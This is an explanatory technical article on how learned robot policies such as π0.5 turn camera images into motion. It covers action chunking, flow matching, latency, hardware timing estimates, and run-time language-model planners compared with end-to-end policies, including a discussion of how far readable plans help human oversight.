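# Inference-time control of robots: latency, computation, reliability and oversight

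## How a learned robot policy turns camera images into motion

Robot control is the computation that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do. For a conventional factory robot, engineers write a program that lists the positions an arm should pass through, and a fast feedback loop holds the arm to them. Research groups and companies increasingly replace this program with a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. The network computes these movements while the robot is operating, often on a computer elsewhere in the building. Each computation takes time, and the robot's surroundings keep changing in the meantime.

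A robot's *policy* is the learned function that maps sensor readings and an instruction to actions. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text. The running example here is π0.5 ("pi oh five"), a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, on a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. π0.5 receives three camera images and an instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and returns 50 actions. The robot carries out one action every 20 milliseconds (50 Hz), so the 50 actions cover one second.

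### One cycle, from picture to picture

The cycle starts when a forward-facing camera and a camera on each wrist take pictures and sensors in the joints report the angles of the arms. The robots in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also have a backward-facing camera, but only the other three are used to compute movements. The robot's own computer shrinks the images and sends them to the machine that runs the model. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), this machine was a workstation in the same building with one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

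The next step is *inference*, one run of the trained model on the new input. π0.5 does this in two stages. It generates a short line of text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements for that subtask. The same network runs both stages, but the text stage runs less often. In the design Black and colleagues describe, the movement stage receives the images and the subtask but not the original instruction. If the text is wrong, the robot works on the wrong subtask until the model generates a new line.

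The policy outputs an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions from a single inference. Each action for this robot has 14 target positions, covering six joints and a gripper on each of its two arms, so a chunk of 50 actions holds 700 numbers.

The *low-level controller*, a conventional control loop with no learned components, carries out the chunk one action at a time. It compares each joint's position with its target and drives the motor in proportion to the difference, with some damping to limit overshoot. On the π0.5 robots, the controller follows the model's targets directly, with no trajectory planner or collision check in between. If a target lies on the far side of a shelf, the arm pushes against the shelf unless the robot's safety system, which acts independently of the policy, triggers a protective stop first.

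After the arms have moved for a while, the cameras supply a new observation and the cycle repeats. In Black, Brown and colleagues' *π0* (2024), which presents the predecessor of π0.5, the 50 Hz robots ran inference every half second, after 25 actions. They executed those actions open-loop, meaning that no new image could alter them. The low-level controller still corrects the joints during that half second, but it receives no images, so it cannot correct for a plate that has slid.

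*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. An open-loop robot would continue the lifting motion without the cup until its next observation. The survey also points out that the missed grasp alone is not enough to identify the cause, because the estimate of the cup's position may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement late.

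### What training fixes and what stays open

Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the network. π0 has 3.3 billion of them. Developers collect recordings of robots doing tasks, usually under human control, and adjust the weights until the recorded actions become likely given the recorded images and instruction. After training, new observations change the robot's next action but not the weights, as Gao and colleagues explain. A robot that drops a plate in the morning is therefore no better at holding plates in the afternoon, unless someone has retrained the model or given the system a memory that carries over.

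Training usually fixes the length of the chunk as well, but many other settings can be changed when the robot runs. The user can change the instruction. Engineers can choose how many of the 50 actions to execute before switching to a new chunk, whether to generate one chunk or pick from several, how many refinement steps to use for each, and which computer runs the model. The π0.5 paper used ten refinement steps, while Black, Galliker and Levine ran fine-tuned versions of the same model with five.

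An *end-to-end policy* is a single trained system that turns sensor input into actions, with no separately written planning or control program in between. Like every learned policy, it has to perform inference repeatedly for as long as the robot works, so "trained end to end" and "inference-time control" can describe the same robot. Both apply to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 robots, whose control the company's researchers call fully end-to-end.

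It is useful to compare these systems by which model computes which decision, when, and on what machine. For some complex tasks, π0 got its subtasks from a separate vision-language model, whereas π0.5 generates its own. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) uses two modules, both on a server. One updates its interpretation of the scene three to five times a second, and the other computes a new action chunk at every control step. In another arrangement, a general large model acts as a run-time planner, choosing or writing the steps that other controllers carry out.

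### How the model generates a chunk

Some VLAs generate actions token by token, the way a language model generates text. In the simplest version, developers divide the range of each joint into bins and assign a token to each bin. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* explains that a chunk then needs one token for every dimension of every action. For the two-arm robot, that makes 700 tokens, which the model must generate in sequence. The FAST tokenizer reduces this number by describing the path of each joint over time as a sum of waves and storing a compressed code for them. Even so, π0-FAST, the version of π0 that uses this tokenizer, needs about 750 ms on an RTX 4090 to generate one second of movement. That allows about 1.3 chunks a second, while the paper gives 10 Hz for the ordinary π0.

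The ordinary π0 uses *flow matching*, which produces all 700 numbers together. The computation starts from a chunk of pure random noise and refines it in n steps, each time applying the rule

A ← A + (1/n)·v(A, o, τ)

Here A is the chunk in its current state, o is the observation, and τ marks progress from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). The network's output v gives the direction and rate at which each number in the chunk should change. Suppose n is 5, and one of the 700 numbers starts at −0.2 and should end at 0.8. Its ideal v is 1.0, and each of the five steps adds 0.2.

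To train the network, developers mix a recorded chunk with noise in varying proportions and have the network predict the difference, recorded chunk minus noise. (The π0 paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with its own update rule.) A single step would be enough if the network could predict the right difference from the start, but pure noise doesn't determine which of several good movements the chunk will become. Early in generation, v points towards something like an average of those movements, and it turns towards one of them only as the chunk takes shape.

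The same images can therefore yield different chunks from different noise. Black, Galliker and Levine illustrate this with a chunk that passes above an obstacle, followed by one that passes below it. Switching from one to the other mid-motion makes the robot jerk. Their method, real-time chunking, addresses this problem by joining chunks while the robot moves.

Refinement takes less time than the number of steps suggests. The large part of the network processes the images and the instruction once per chunk and stores the intermediate results. Each step then runs only a smaller *action expert*, which has about 300 million of π0's 3.3 billion parameters. Black and colleagues report that π0's ten steps took 27 ms in total, compared with 46 ms for processing the observation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes another company's VLA that also starts from Gaussian noise, takes five steps and needs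 80 ms on the same type of card.

π0.5 combines both methods. It trains on action tokens, because training goes faster that way, and learns flow matching in a later phase for use on the robot.

### Latency, delay and the age of an action

*Latency* is the time one request takes, and *throughput* is the amount of work a system completes per second. High throughput does not guarantee a fast response. Plain π0.5 with five refinement steps computes its 50 actions in 76 ms, or about 650 actions a second, which is thirteen times what the robot can use. But if a plate starts to slide, the robot still cannot respond with a newly computed movement for at least 76 ms. Published throughput figures can also leave out part of the delay. Those in *Acting While Understanding*, for instance, cover only the server's computation, and communication adds another 10 to 15 ms in the real control loop.

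*Inference delay* is the time between taking an observation and receiving the actions computed from it, including network time. *PhyAI* (2026) uses the widest sensible definition, from the start of sensor capture to the moment the low-level controller accepts the chunk, which includes image preparation, transfer and any queueing at the server. For the stationary two-arm robot, Black, Galliker and Levine measured a total of 109 ms: 97 ms for the model with real-time chunking (76 ms without it), 7 ms for the network, and between 4 and 5 ms for resizing images and everything else. Their mobile robot, which had a weaker onboard computer, took 139 ms. Both totals are within the range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds that *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives as typical for large VLAs.

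Those totals are averages. The variation from one request to the next, called *jitter*, had a standard deviation of 2.3 ms on the stationary robot and 6.7 ms on the mobile one over 50 calls. Almost all of it arose outside the model, whose own running time varied by less than 0.3 ms. A few milliseconds can matter because actions go out at fixed ticks, 20 ms apart. The mobile robot's average of 139 ms falls just before the tick at 140 ms. If its delays scatter evenly around the average, more than four in ten chunks miss that tick and wait for the one at 160 ms. Fifty calls are too few to measure *tail latency*, the delay of the slowest few requests in a hundred or a thousand.

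The *prediction horizon* is the number of actions in a chunk, here 50, and the *execution horizon* is the number the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk, here 25. The symbol H means the prediction horizon in Black, Galliker and Levine's paper but the execution horizon in *VLALagBench* (2026), which uses K for the prediction horizon.

These numbers determine the *action age*, the time between an observation and the execution of an action computed from it. If the stationary robot works asynchronously, it executes one chunk while the model computes the next. The cameras take their pictures at time zero, and the new chunk arrives after 109 ms. The next tick is the sixth, at 120 ms. (The usual formula for delay in steps rounds down to five, but a chunk that arrives between two ticks has to wait for the later one; the paper itself uses about six.) The robot skips the first six actions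 of the chunk because their scheduled times have passed, and executes the next 25, numbers 7 to 31. Their action ages range from 120 ms for number 7 to 600 ms for number 31.

Inference took about a tenth of a second, but the robot acts on images up to six tenths of a second old. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives general bounds on this age. With a delay of d steps and an execution horizon of e steps, each action is based on an observation between d and d + e steps old. In this example, most of the maximum age comes from the execution horizon. Halving the inference delay would take about 60 ms off the age of the oldest observation used, whereas executing 10 actions per chunk instead of 25 would take off 300 ms. But the execution horizon must be at least as long as the delay, or the robot runs out of actions while it waits for the next chunk. A shorter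 horizon also means switching chunks more often, which creates more chances for successive chunks to conflict.

Delay also makes the robot use predictions that reach further ahead. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with a chunk of 12 actions, an execution horizon of 8 and a delay of 4 steps. Without the delay, the robot would use the first eight predictions and discard the rest. With it, the robot skips the first four and uses the last four, which are the furthest ahead of the outdated image they were all predicted from.

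### Why a late answer matters more to a robot than to a chatbot

Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) contrasts a slow language model, which annoys its user, with a slow robot model, which may spill hot coffee in someone's lap. A chatbot's reply is normally as correct after ten seconds as after one, because the question has stayed the same. But the scene around a robot changes while the model computes a chunk of actions, so a movement that was right for the camera image can be wrong by the time the robot makes it.

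Under *synchronous execution*, the robot stands still until the next chunk is ready, which is how Physical Intelligence originally ran π0 and π0.5. This is reasonable for an arm that can hold its position over a table where nothing else moves, but it doesn't work for a robot that is in the middle of a catch or has to keep its balance. Even for the arm, the pauses waste time and change the robot's dynamics in ways the model has not learned to handle, because the training data contain no such pauses. Under *asynchronous execution*, the robot keeps moving while the next chunk is computed, so its actions are based on increasingly old observations.

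How much the age of an observation matters depends on the task. Sendai and colleagues measured this on simulated tabletop tasks, LIBERO Spatial, using a small VLA of 450 million parameters and 50 runs for each of ten tasks. The policy succeeded in 81.8% of runs when it executed 10 actions per chunk with no delay. Success fell to 72.2% at 50 actions per chunk, and to 64.4% at 40 actions per chunk with a delay of ten steps. These tasks don't involve catching or chasing objects, so the loss presumably comes from small errors that build up before a new observation can correct them. On 12 faster simulated tasks from the Kinetix suite, which involve motions like throwing, catching and balancing, a policy that switched to each new chunk on arrival succeeded much less often once the delay reached three steps.

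## Planning with a large model at run time compared with end-to-end policies

π0.5 names subtasks and computes movements in one network. Other robots split these jobs between a general language model and a set of separate skills, and some policies never name a subtask. The choice of design affects what an engineer can change without retraining, what a person can read before the arm moves, and how fast the robot can respond. Clearing a table can illustrate these differences, with a plate and a cup that have to go into a tub and a used napkin that has to go into the bin.

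### A general model that calls skills or writes code

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a large language model to break a request into small steps. In an example from Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model could work out that a robot dealing with a spill first had to get a rag and go to the spill, but other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements. A language model alone may also propose steps that the robot cannot perform. SayCan therefore grounds its plans in *affordances*, the actions the robot can take in its current surroundings, as Fu, Yu and colleagues note in *CaP-X* (2026).

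A run-time planner of this kind receives the instruction to clear the table, a picture or description of the scene, and a list of skills such as pick(object) and place(object, location). It selects pick(plate), a controller computes the joint angles and carries out the grasp, and the planner then selects place(plate, tub).

Code as Policies, also from 2022, has the language model write a whole program. The program can call perception functions, so for the table it might find every object, then send the dishes to the tub and the rest to the bin. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, point out that once such a program is running, its code determines what happens next, without further input from the model. If the cup slips out of the gripper and the program doesn't check the grasp, the arm still moves to the tub and opens its empty gripper there.

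Early systems of this type relied on skills hand-tuned by engineers. Fu and colleagues mention one function, stack_objs_in_order(), that does most of a stacking task in one call. To measure how much such functions contribute, they had 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The average success rate fell steadily as they replaced the ready-made skills with basic functions, such as one that finds the joint angles for a given gripper position. With basic functions and a single attempt, no model matched the researchers' own debugged scripts, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials.

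Feedback closed much of the performance gap between basic functions and ready-made skills. When Gemini 3 Pro could read its program's output and a written description of changes in the scene, it did better with basic functions than it had in one attempt with ready-made skills. Most models did worse when they received raw camera images instead of the description.

Newer systems query the model again after every skill. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a project at Stanford and Caltech in which a humanoid robot tidies a kitchen that is new to it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the cloud, calls five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies only what should happen and where. A gaming laptop computes the arm's path. If the hand closes on nothing, the robot tries another grasp or a different position. If that fails too, Astra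 receives an error report and changes the plan. The robot stands still while it waits for Astra. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

Ge and colleagues compared having a model write a whole program in advance with having it choose the next step after every tool call. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted five simulated tasks five times in each condition, using the same tools. They succeeded in 24% of episodes when they wrote the program in advance and 56% when they chose after every call. Much of the gap comes from one task, swapping blocks, where the rates were 10% and 90%. On the other four tasks together, they were 27.5% and 47.5%. When choosing after every call, Astra took about two and a half minutes longer per episode, while Opus finished sooner.

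### A single policy from image to movement

The first VLA was Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. Its developers further trained existing vision-language models on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the position and rotation of the gripper. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which the robot successfully moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the link between her name and her face must have come from the web data. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

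Later VLAs are smaller and produce actions in chunks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of robots directed by general models, groups π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 together because both generate continuous actions.

A VLA without a subtask stage receives the camera images and the instruction "clear the table", and returns perhaps a second of joint positions. The system contains no explicit list of steps. The robot starts with the plate because, given these images, the training data make a movement towards the plate likely. An engineer who wants the napkin to go first can reword the instruction, but if that has no effect, the engineer must collect new demonstrations and train the model further. The designer of a test for humanoid robots, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, says that someone usually steers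 the robot through a task hundreds of times. He thinks this effort is well directed because ordering the steps of a task is the easy part.

Rewording an instruction sometimes has no effect. In an example from Driess and colleagues, a table-clearing robot running the policy π0 is told to put a spoon in the bin but grasps a piece of trash instead. They trace such failures to training, when error signals from the initially random action expert flow back into the pretrained network and damage its ability to follow language. Blocking those signals corrected the failure with the spoon.

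Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 combines known skills in new ways but still depends on guidance for complex tasks, according to Turkmenistan Live's *Робот Pi0.7 начал осваивать задачи, которым его не учили* (2026). A robot running the model cooked sweet potato in an air fryer by following step-by-step instructions, although the training data included only two examples of such a device. It could make toast only when someone supplied the steps.

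### A slow model above a fast one

A layered system supplies the steps automatically. Qin and colleagues argue that VLAs alone cannot reliably keep track of a long task, revise the plan when the scene changes or recover from failures. In what they call *agentic robots*, a general model does this and coordinates VLAs or other policies as skills.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement at two companies. In Figure's Helix, the upper layer is a language model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models available, which keeps its latency low. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 pairs a VLA with a planner called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini trained further in *embodied reasoning*, or reasoning about space, objects and physical tasks. The planner responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's quicker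 general models. The VLA also generates text. In an announcement reprinted in IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2025), Google says the VLA "thinks before taking action and shows its process".

In such a system the planner sends an instruction such as "put the plate in the tub" to the VLA, which computes one action chunk after another until the plate is there. The planner then compares the new images with the task and sends the next instruction. The VLA keeps receiving images in the meantime, so it can follow a sliding plate even if the planner takes several seconds to send its next instruction. Each layer needs a different kind of record of the past. Qin and colleagues describe a system called MEM, which gives the fast policy a short video history and the slow one written summaries of earlier events.

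Companies can also use an off-the-shelf model as the upper layer. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus. π0.5 has both levels in one network, so its developers cannot replace the planner without changing the rest.

The designs compare as follows for a robot that clears tables:

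| | Planner with skills | End-to-end VLA | Layered system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes possible without retraining | Planner, prompt, skill list, program code | Instruction, execution horizon and similar settings | Planner and prompt, but not the VLA's skills |
| Readable before the robot moves | Next skill and its target, or the whole program | The instruction; in π0.5 also the subtask | The line sent to the VLA, plus any reasoning text |
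| Typical error | Wrong step, or a failed grasp that no check catches | Wrong object or clumsy movement, with no stated reason | Wrong line from the planner, or a good line that the VLA carries out badly |
| Reaction to a change in the scene | Seconds or longer for a new decision | About a tenth of a second for a new chunk | VLA speed for movement, planner speed for a new plan |
| Data for a new task | None, if the existing skills are enough | Often hundreds of demonstrations | None for new combinations of skills; demonstrations for new movements |

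### Wrong plans and failed movements

*Butter-Bench* tests the planner on its own. Its developer, Andon Labs, chose a wheeled robot with conventional navigation software and no arms, so that no VLA could affect the result. The language model received photographs and a map, and selected actions such as driving, turning, navigating to a point or sending a message. The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Six models each made five attempts at the full job and at each of five parts of it. Three people did the same through a web interface, without advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

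The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 12 of its 30 runs (40%), while the human participants averaged 95%. Finding the delivered packages was the easiest part, and three models succeeded every time. No model ever detected that the recipient had moved from the spot marked on the map and requested his location. Only 3 of 30 runs met the requirement to wait until he confirmed that he had taken the butter. With Grok 4 in control, the robot announced the delivery and left for its charger six seconds later.

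Claude Opus 4.1 completed 60% of the runs that required breaking a long route into short legs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because failed attempts nudged the robot around a corner until the kitchen came within range. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner from Google's layered system, completed 8 of 30 runs, four fewer than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference is too small to show that robotics training hurts performance, but there is no sign here that it helps.

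All of these models date from 2025. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports a November 2026 test of nine much stronger models, which wrote code for a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Every model earned full marks for steering through a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the persistent problem, and the models often had a workable plan that the hand could not carry out. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once despite being told that it was fragile.

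In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave the same models several ways of controlling the same robots. They work at Anthropic, which makes most of the models they tested. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts when it commanded each movement of the gripper itself. A trained VLA called MolmoAct reaches 86%, according to Understanding Robots.

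The language models then supervised MolmoAct, accepting, adjusting or replacing every action it proposed. This succeeded far more often than direct control, but MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the supervisors. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the tests, lowered MolmoAct's success rate more than two older Claude models did, because it overrode good actions too often. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, where the strongest of the supervisors completed some attempts. The upper layer is much more closely involved here than in Gemini Robotics 1.5, so these results don't show that handing a VLA one subtask at a time also lowers success.

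### Planners against trained policies

Direct comparisons favour general models when the instruction or the layout is unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues compared their code-writing agent with three VLAs on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which alters the original LIBERO tasks. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 succeeded in 25% of runs on average and the agent in 20%. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, π0.5 succeeded in less than 1% and the agent in 16%. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero throughout. Fu and colleagues attribute the VLAs' failures to the narrow set of instructions in their training. The agent still failed in about four-fifths of runs, despite aids such as a motion planner, a tool for locating named objects, and several candidate programs at each turn.

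Results are similar on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Qin and colleagues report an average success rate of 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra, 19.34% for the best trained policy they list and 6.91% for π0.5. Astra chose the gripper positions itself here, without ready-made skills. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that, on individual tasks, Astra excelled when knowledge was needed, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise manipulation. The reverse was true of the trained policies, so a couple more precision tasks could have changed the ranking. Ge and colleagues also cite leaderboard results in which trained policies keep a median of 12 to 16% of their success after objects are rearranged at random, compared with 87% for Astra.

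General models improve further when they can call complete motions instead of single gripper positions. On five RoboDojo tasks, Ge and colleagues found that this raised the success rate of four models from 18% to 53%, although some of the gain came from tools built around particular tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 60%, compared with 58.1% for the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. Opus ran only 25 episodes and the leaderboard uses a different test protocol, so these results show at most that the two perform equally well. The trained policy did much better at folding clothes, with 80% success compared with 40% for Opus.

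The two approaches differ more clearly in speed. Opus took 13.4 minutes per episode on average. In another test that Understanding Robots describes, Claude Opus 5 put a block into a bowl covered by a piece of paper in seven minutes, and a specialised model did it in seven seconds. Seven minutes may be acceptable for a table that nobody is using, but legged robots need much faster decisions. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one directly would take about 83 decisions a second, and current general models manage 0.2 to 0.4. Better tools can reduce the number of decisions. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra stood three bottles upright. After it received controls that let it send several commands at once, its median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes and its successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, with no change to the model.

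### Whether a readable plan makes oversight easier

Fu and colleagues list a lack of interpretability among the weaknesses of VLAs. A planner's output looks much easier to oversee. A person who reads place(napkin, tub) can see that the napkin is about to go to the wrong place, but couldn't tell that from 700 joint positions.

A plan written in words leaves out most of the movement. In Ge and colleagues' system, a single pick-and-place call covers the approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat. "Put the plate in the tub" could describe either an arm that lifts the plate over the cup or one that sweeps the cup onto the floor. If the skill is a neural network, the plan doesn't show which will happen. With flow matching, a difference in the starting noise alone can change the outcome.

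Some kinds of text also constrain the robot more than others. A program constrains it most, because the robot executes the same lines that a person can read. The subtask in π0.5 is only one input to the movement stage, and the spoon that π0 left on the table shows that an instruction can have little effect. Reasoning that a model writes before its command may constrain the robot even less, since the command need not follow from it.

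The model's written reasoning can also be wrong about the scene. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot through an office, with a crosshair drawn on the camera image. The model wrote that a small trash can was left of the crosshair, out of the way, and that it was safe to proceed. The can was actually directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. A supervisor would have had no grounds to object from the reasoning alone, but might have spotted the error by also looking at the camera image.

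Defenders of run-time planners can reply that even a partial check is useful because it happens before the robot moves. A person or a simple program can reject a plan that sends the napkin to the tub or the robot into a room it should not enter. Fu and colleagues' system, for example, lets a person give corrections between turns. A planner that takes several seconds per decision leaves time for a person to intervene, whereas no one can approve each action of a 50 Hz policy.

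Software can check the planned motion as well as the words of the plan. Ge and colleagues' software computes the full path of each tool call and tests it against the limits of the arm and the geometry of the scene before the arm moves. This works because the path exists in advance, and it would work just as well if the plan were unreadable. Software could also test the path in a VLA's chunk, but that path covers only the next second or so, which is too short to show where the plate will end up. Geometric checks cannot detect that the arm is about to throw away the wrong object.

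The value of reading plans therefore depends on where a robot's errors come from. Many of the *Butter-Bench* failures would have been visible in the list of actions. For example, anyone who knew that the robot should wait after sending the delivery message would have spotted the command to return to the charger straight away. But a program for loading a dishwasher can look sensible and the robot can still break a dish. Using another model to check the robot also introduces errors. On familiar tasks, for example, supervisors overrode good actions from MolmoAct.

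## The time and hardware that one inference needs

How fast a robot can respond depends on both its policy and the computer that runs it. On an RTX 4090 desktop card, π0.5 takes about 76 ms to produce a chunk of 50 actions. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.4 seconds for the same model with ordinary software on a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer that a robot can carry and power from its battery. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second finishes a chunk in one second, so it would run out of actions before the next chunk was ready.

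### The stages of one inference

In π0, an image encoder with 400 million parameters turns each camera image into 256 *tokens*, lists of numbers that each describe one patch of the image. Three cameras produce 768 tokens, and a typical instruction adds about 32. A language model with 2 billion parameters then processes these roughly 800 tokens in a single pass. The action expert uses the stored intermediate results from that pass to refine the chunk in ten steps. Data also has to move between the stages and, if the model runs on another computer, across a network.

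The slowest stage varies by model. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running VLAs, reports timings on an RTX 5070, another desktop card. For π0, the language model took 54% of the time and the image encoder 21%, leaving about a quarter for generating actions. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, the language model took 21% and generating actions took nearly half, even with just four refinement steps.

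### Estimating the time from compute and memory

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, present a tool called VLA-Perf that estimates these times without running the model. They work at NVIDIA Research, and NVIDIA makes all the chips they compare. Their method is a *roofline* estimate, which gives the best performance that a chip could achieve. For each operation in the network, such as multiplying two matrices, the chip has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the time:

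time per operation = max(calculations ÷ computing speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes the chip can read or write per second. VLA-Perf adds up the times of all operations. For each transfer over a network, it also adds the network's basic delay and the number of bytes divided by the network bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth can limit the speed of inference, as it does for the action expert. The action expert has 293 million weights of two bytes each, or 585 MB. The fast memory on the chip is too small to hold them, so the chip reads them from main memory again for each of the ten steps, for a total of 5.85 GB. An RTX 4090 reads 1,008 GB per second, so this takes 5.8 ms. The calculations take only about 1.8 ms, because the chip applies each weight to 50 actions per step.

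The language model applies each of its weights to 800 tokens. On the same card, reading 2 billion weights takes 3.9 ms, but the 3.2 trillion calculations take 19 ms, so computing speed sets the limit. The image encoder also processes hundreds of tokens at once, with the same result. Jiang and colleagues' full estimates, which cover the remaining operations too, are slightly higher:

| | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
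| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of computer | On the robot | Desktop card | Data-centre chip |
| Computing speed (trillion calculations per second) | 400 | 165 | 1,750 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 270 | 1,008 | 8,000 |
| Image encoding | 6.1 ms | 4.0 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Language-model pass | 20.3 ms | 19.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Action generation, ten steps | 26.2 ms | 7.3 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Total for π0 | 52.6 ms | 31.1 ms | 3.2 ms |

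Thor, the successor to Orin, has more than twice the computing speed of the RTX 4090 but about a quarter of the memory bandwidth, so memory bandwidth limits all three stages on Thor. Thor runs the language model almost as fast as the RTX 4090 but takes more than three times as long to generate the actions.

### Larger models, more steps and longer memory

Jiang and colleagues also estimated speeds for hypothetical larger versions of π0, built from bigger standard components. Inference time grows roughly in proportion to model size. A 16.7-billion-parameter version would produce 2.1 chunks a second on Thor and would not fit into the RTX 4090's memory. An 81-billion-parameter version would run at 9.6 Hz on a B100, close to the 10 Hz that Jiang and colleagues consider acceptable for a robot.

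Adding refinement steps slows inference considerably because the chip has to read the action expert's weights again for each step. Going from 10 steps to 50 on a B100 makes action generation take five times as long and the whole inference 2.15 times as long. Lengthening the chunk from 50 actions to 250 adds just 11% to the total time, since one reading of the weights serves every action in the chunk. Generating actions token by token is the slowest method, because the chip has to read the language model's weights for each of 700 tokens. That would take 328 ms on a B100, about a hundred times as long as flow matching.

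π0 bases each chunk on the current images alone. A policy that has to remember where it put a cup needs earlier images too, and Jiang and colleagues modelled this by keeping the language model's intermediate results for past images. With 100 past time steps, an inference takes 123 ms on Thor and 117 ms on an RTX 4090. With 1,000, which is 100 seconds of memory at ten images a second from each camera, it takes 768 ms and 901 ms. A B100 would still manage 85 ms, but 10,000 steps would slow it to 824 ms and take up 137 GB of memory.

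### Adding a network

A mobile robot can't carry a B100, but it can send its images to one. VLA-Perf estimates that π0 on a B100 responds in 8.4 ms over WiFi 7 and 27.8 ms over 5G, both faster than running it on a Thor on the robot. With a 4G connection to a distant data centre, the response takes 273.4 ms. Computation takes only about 3 ms of that, the basic network delay takes 250 ms (125 ms in each direction), and sending the data takes most of the rest. These estimates assume a constant network delay and a server that serves only one robot.

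Running everything on Thor would in most cases be faster than dividing the work between robot and server. The action expert is small enough to run on the robot, but the robot would then have to download the language model's intermediate results, which are much larger than a finished chunk. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this download takes 43.7 ms over WiFi 7 and 257.7 ms over 5G.

Over the 4G connection, sending images asynchronously raises throughput but does not reduce latency. If the robot waits for each chunk before sending new images, it receives 3.7 chunks a second. If it sends images as fast as the connection allows, without waiting, it receives about 50 a second, with around 14 requests in progress at any time. Each chunk is still based on images that are 273 ms old when it arrives.

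For a sense of scale, suppose a person reaches across the table at 0.5 m/s while the robot is clearing it. The hand moves half a millimetre per millisecond:

| Where π0 runs | Predicted delay | Distance the hand moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B100, no network | 3.2 ms | 1.6 mm |
| B100 over WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms | 4.2 mm |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1.4 cm |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 ms | 1.6 cm |
| Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2.6 cm |
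| B100 over 4G, distant data centre | 273.4 ms | 13.7 cm |

These distances apply to the first action the robot takes from the new chunk. By the last of 25 actions executed at 50 Hz, the hand has moved another 24 cm.

### Predictions and measurements

VLA-Perf's figures are best cases because they assume that the chip always reaches its full computing speed or memory bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues checked them against measurements of a version of π0 that Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had carefully tuned for the RTX 4090 in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*. The tuned version reached 73% of the predicted speed with one camera and 83% with three. With three cameras, it took 36.8 ms instead of the predicted 30.4 ms.

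That check covers only one card, and the gap on Thor is much larger. In *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*, a Jetson AI Lab tutorial on an NVIDIA site, π0.5 takes about 132 ms with 16-bit numbers, the format VLA-Perf assumes. Yang and colleagues' tuned version takes 133 ms. π0.5 differs slightly from π0, but the two are similar in size, and taking 132 ms would mean running at only 40% of the predicted speed. The hand moves 6.6 cm in that time. Until someone gets much closer to the predicted 52.6 ms, that figure is better understood as a limit than as the response time a robot builder can expect.

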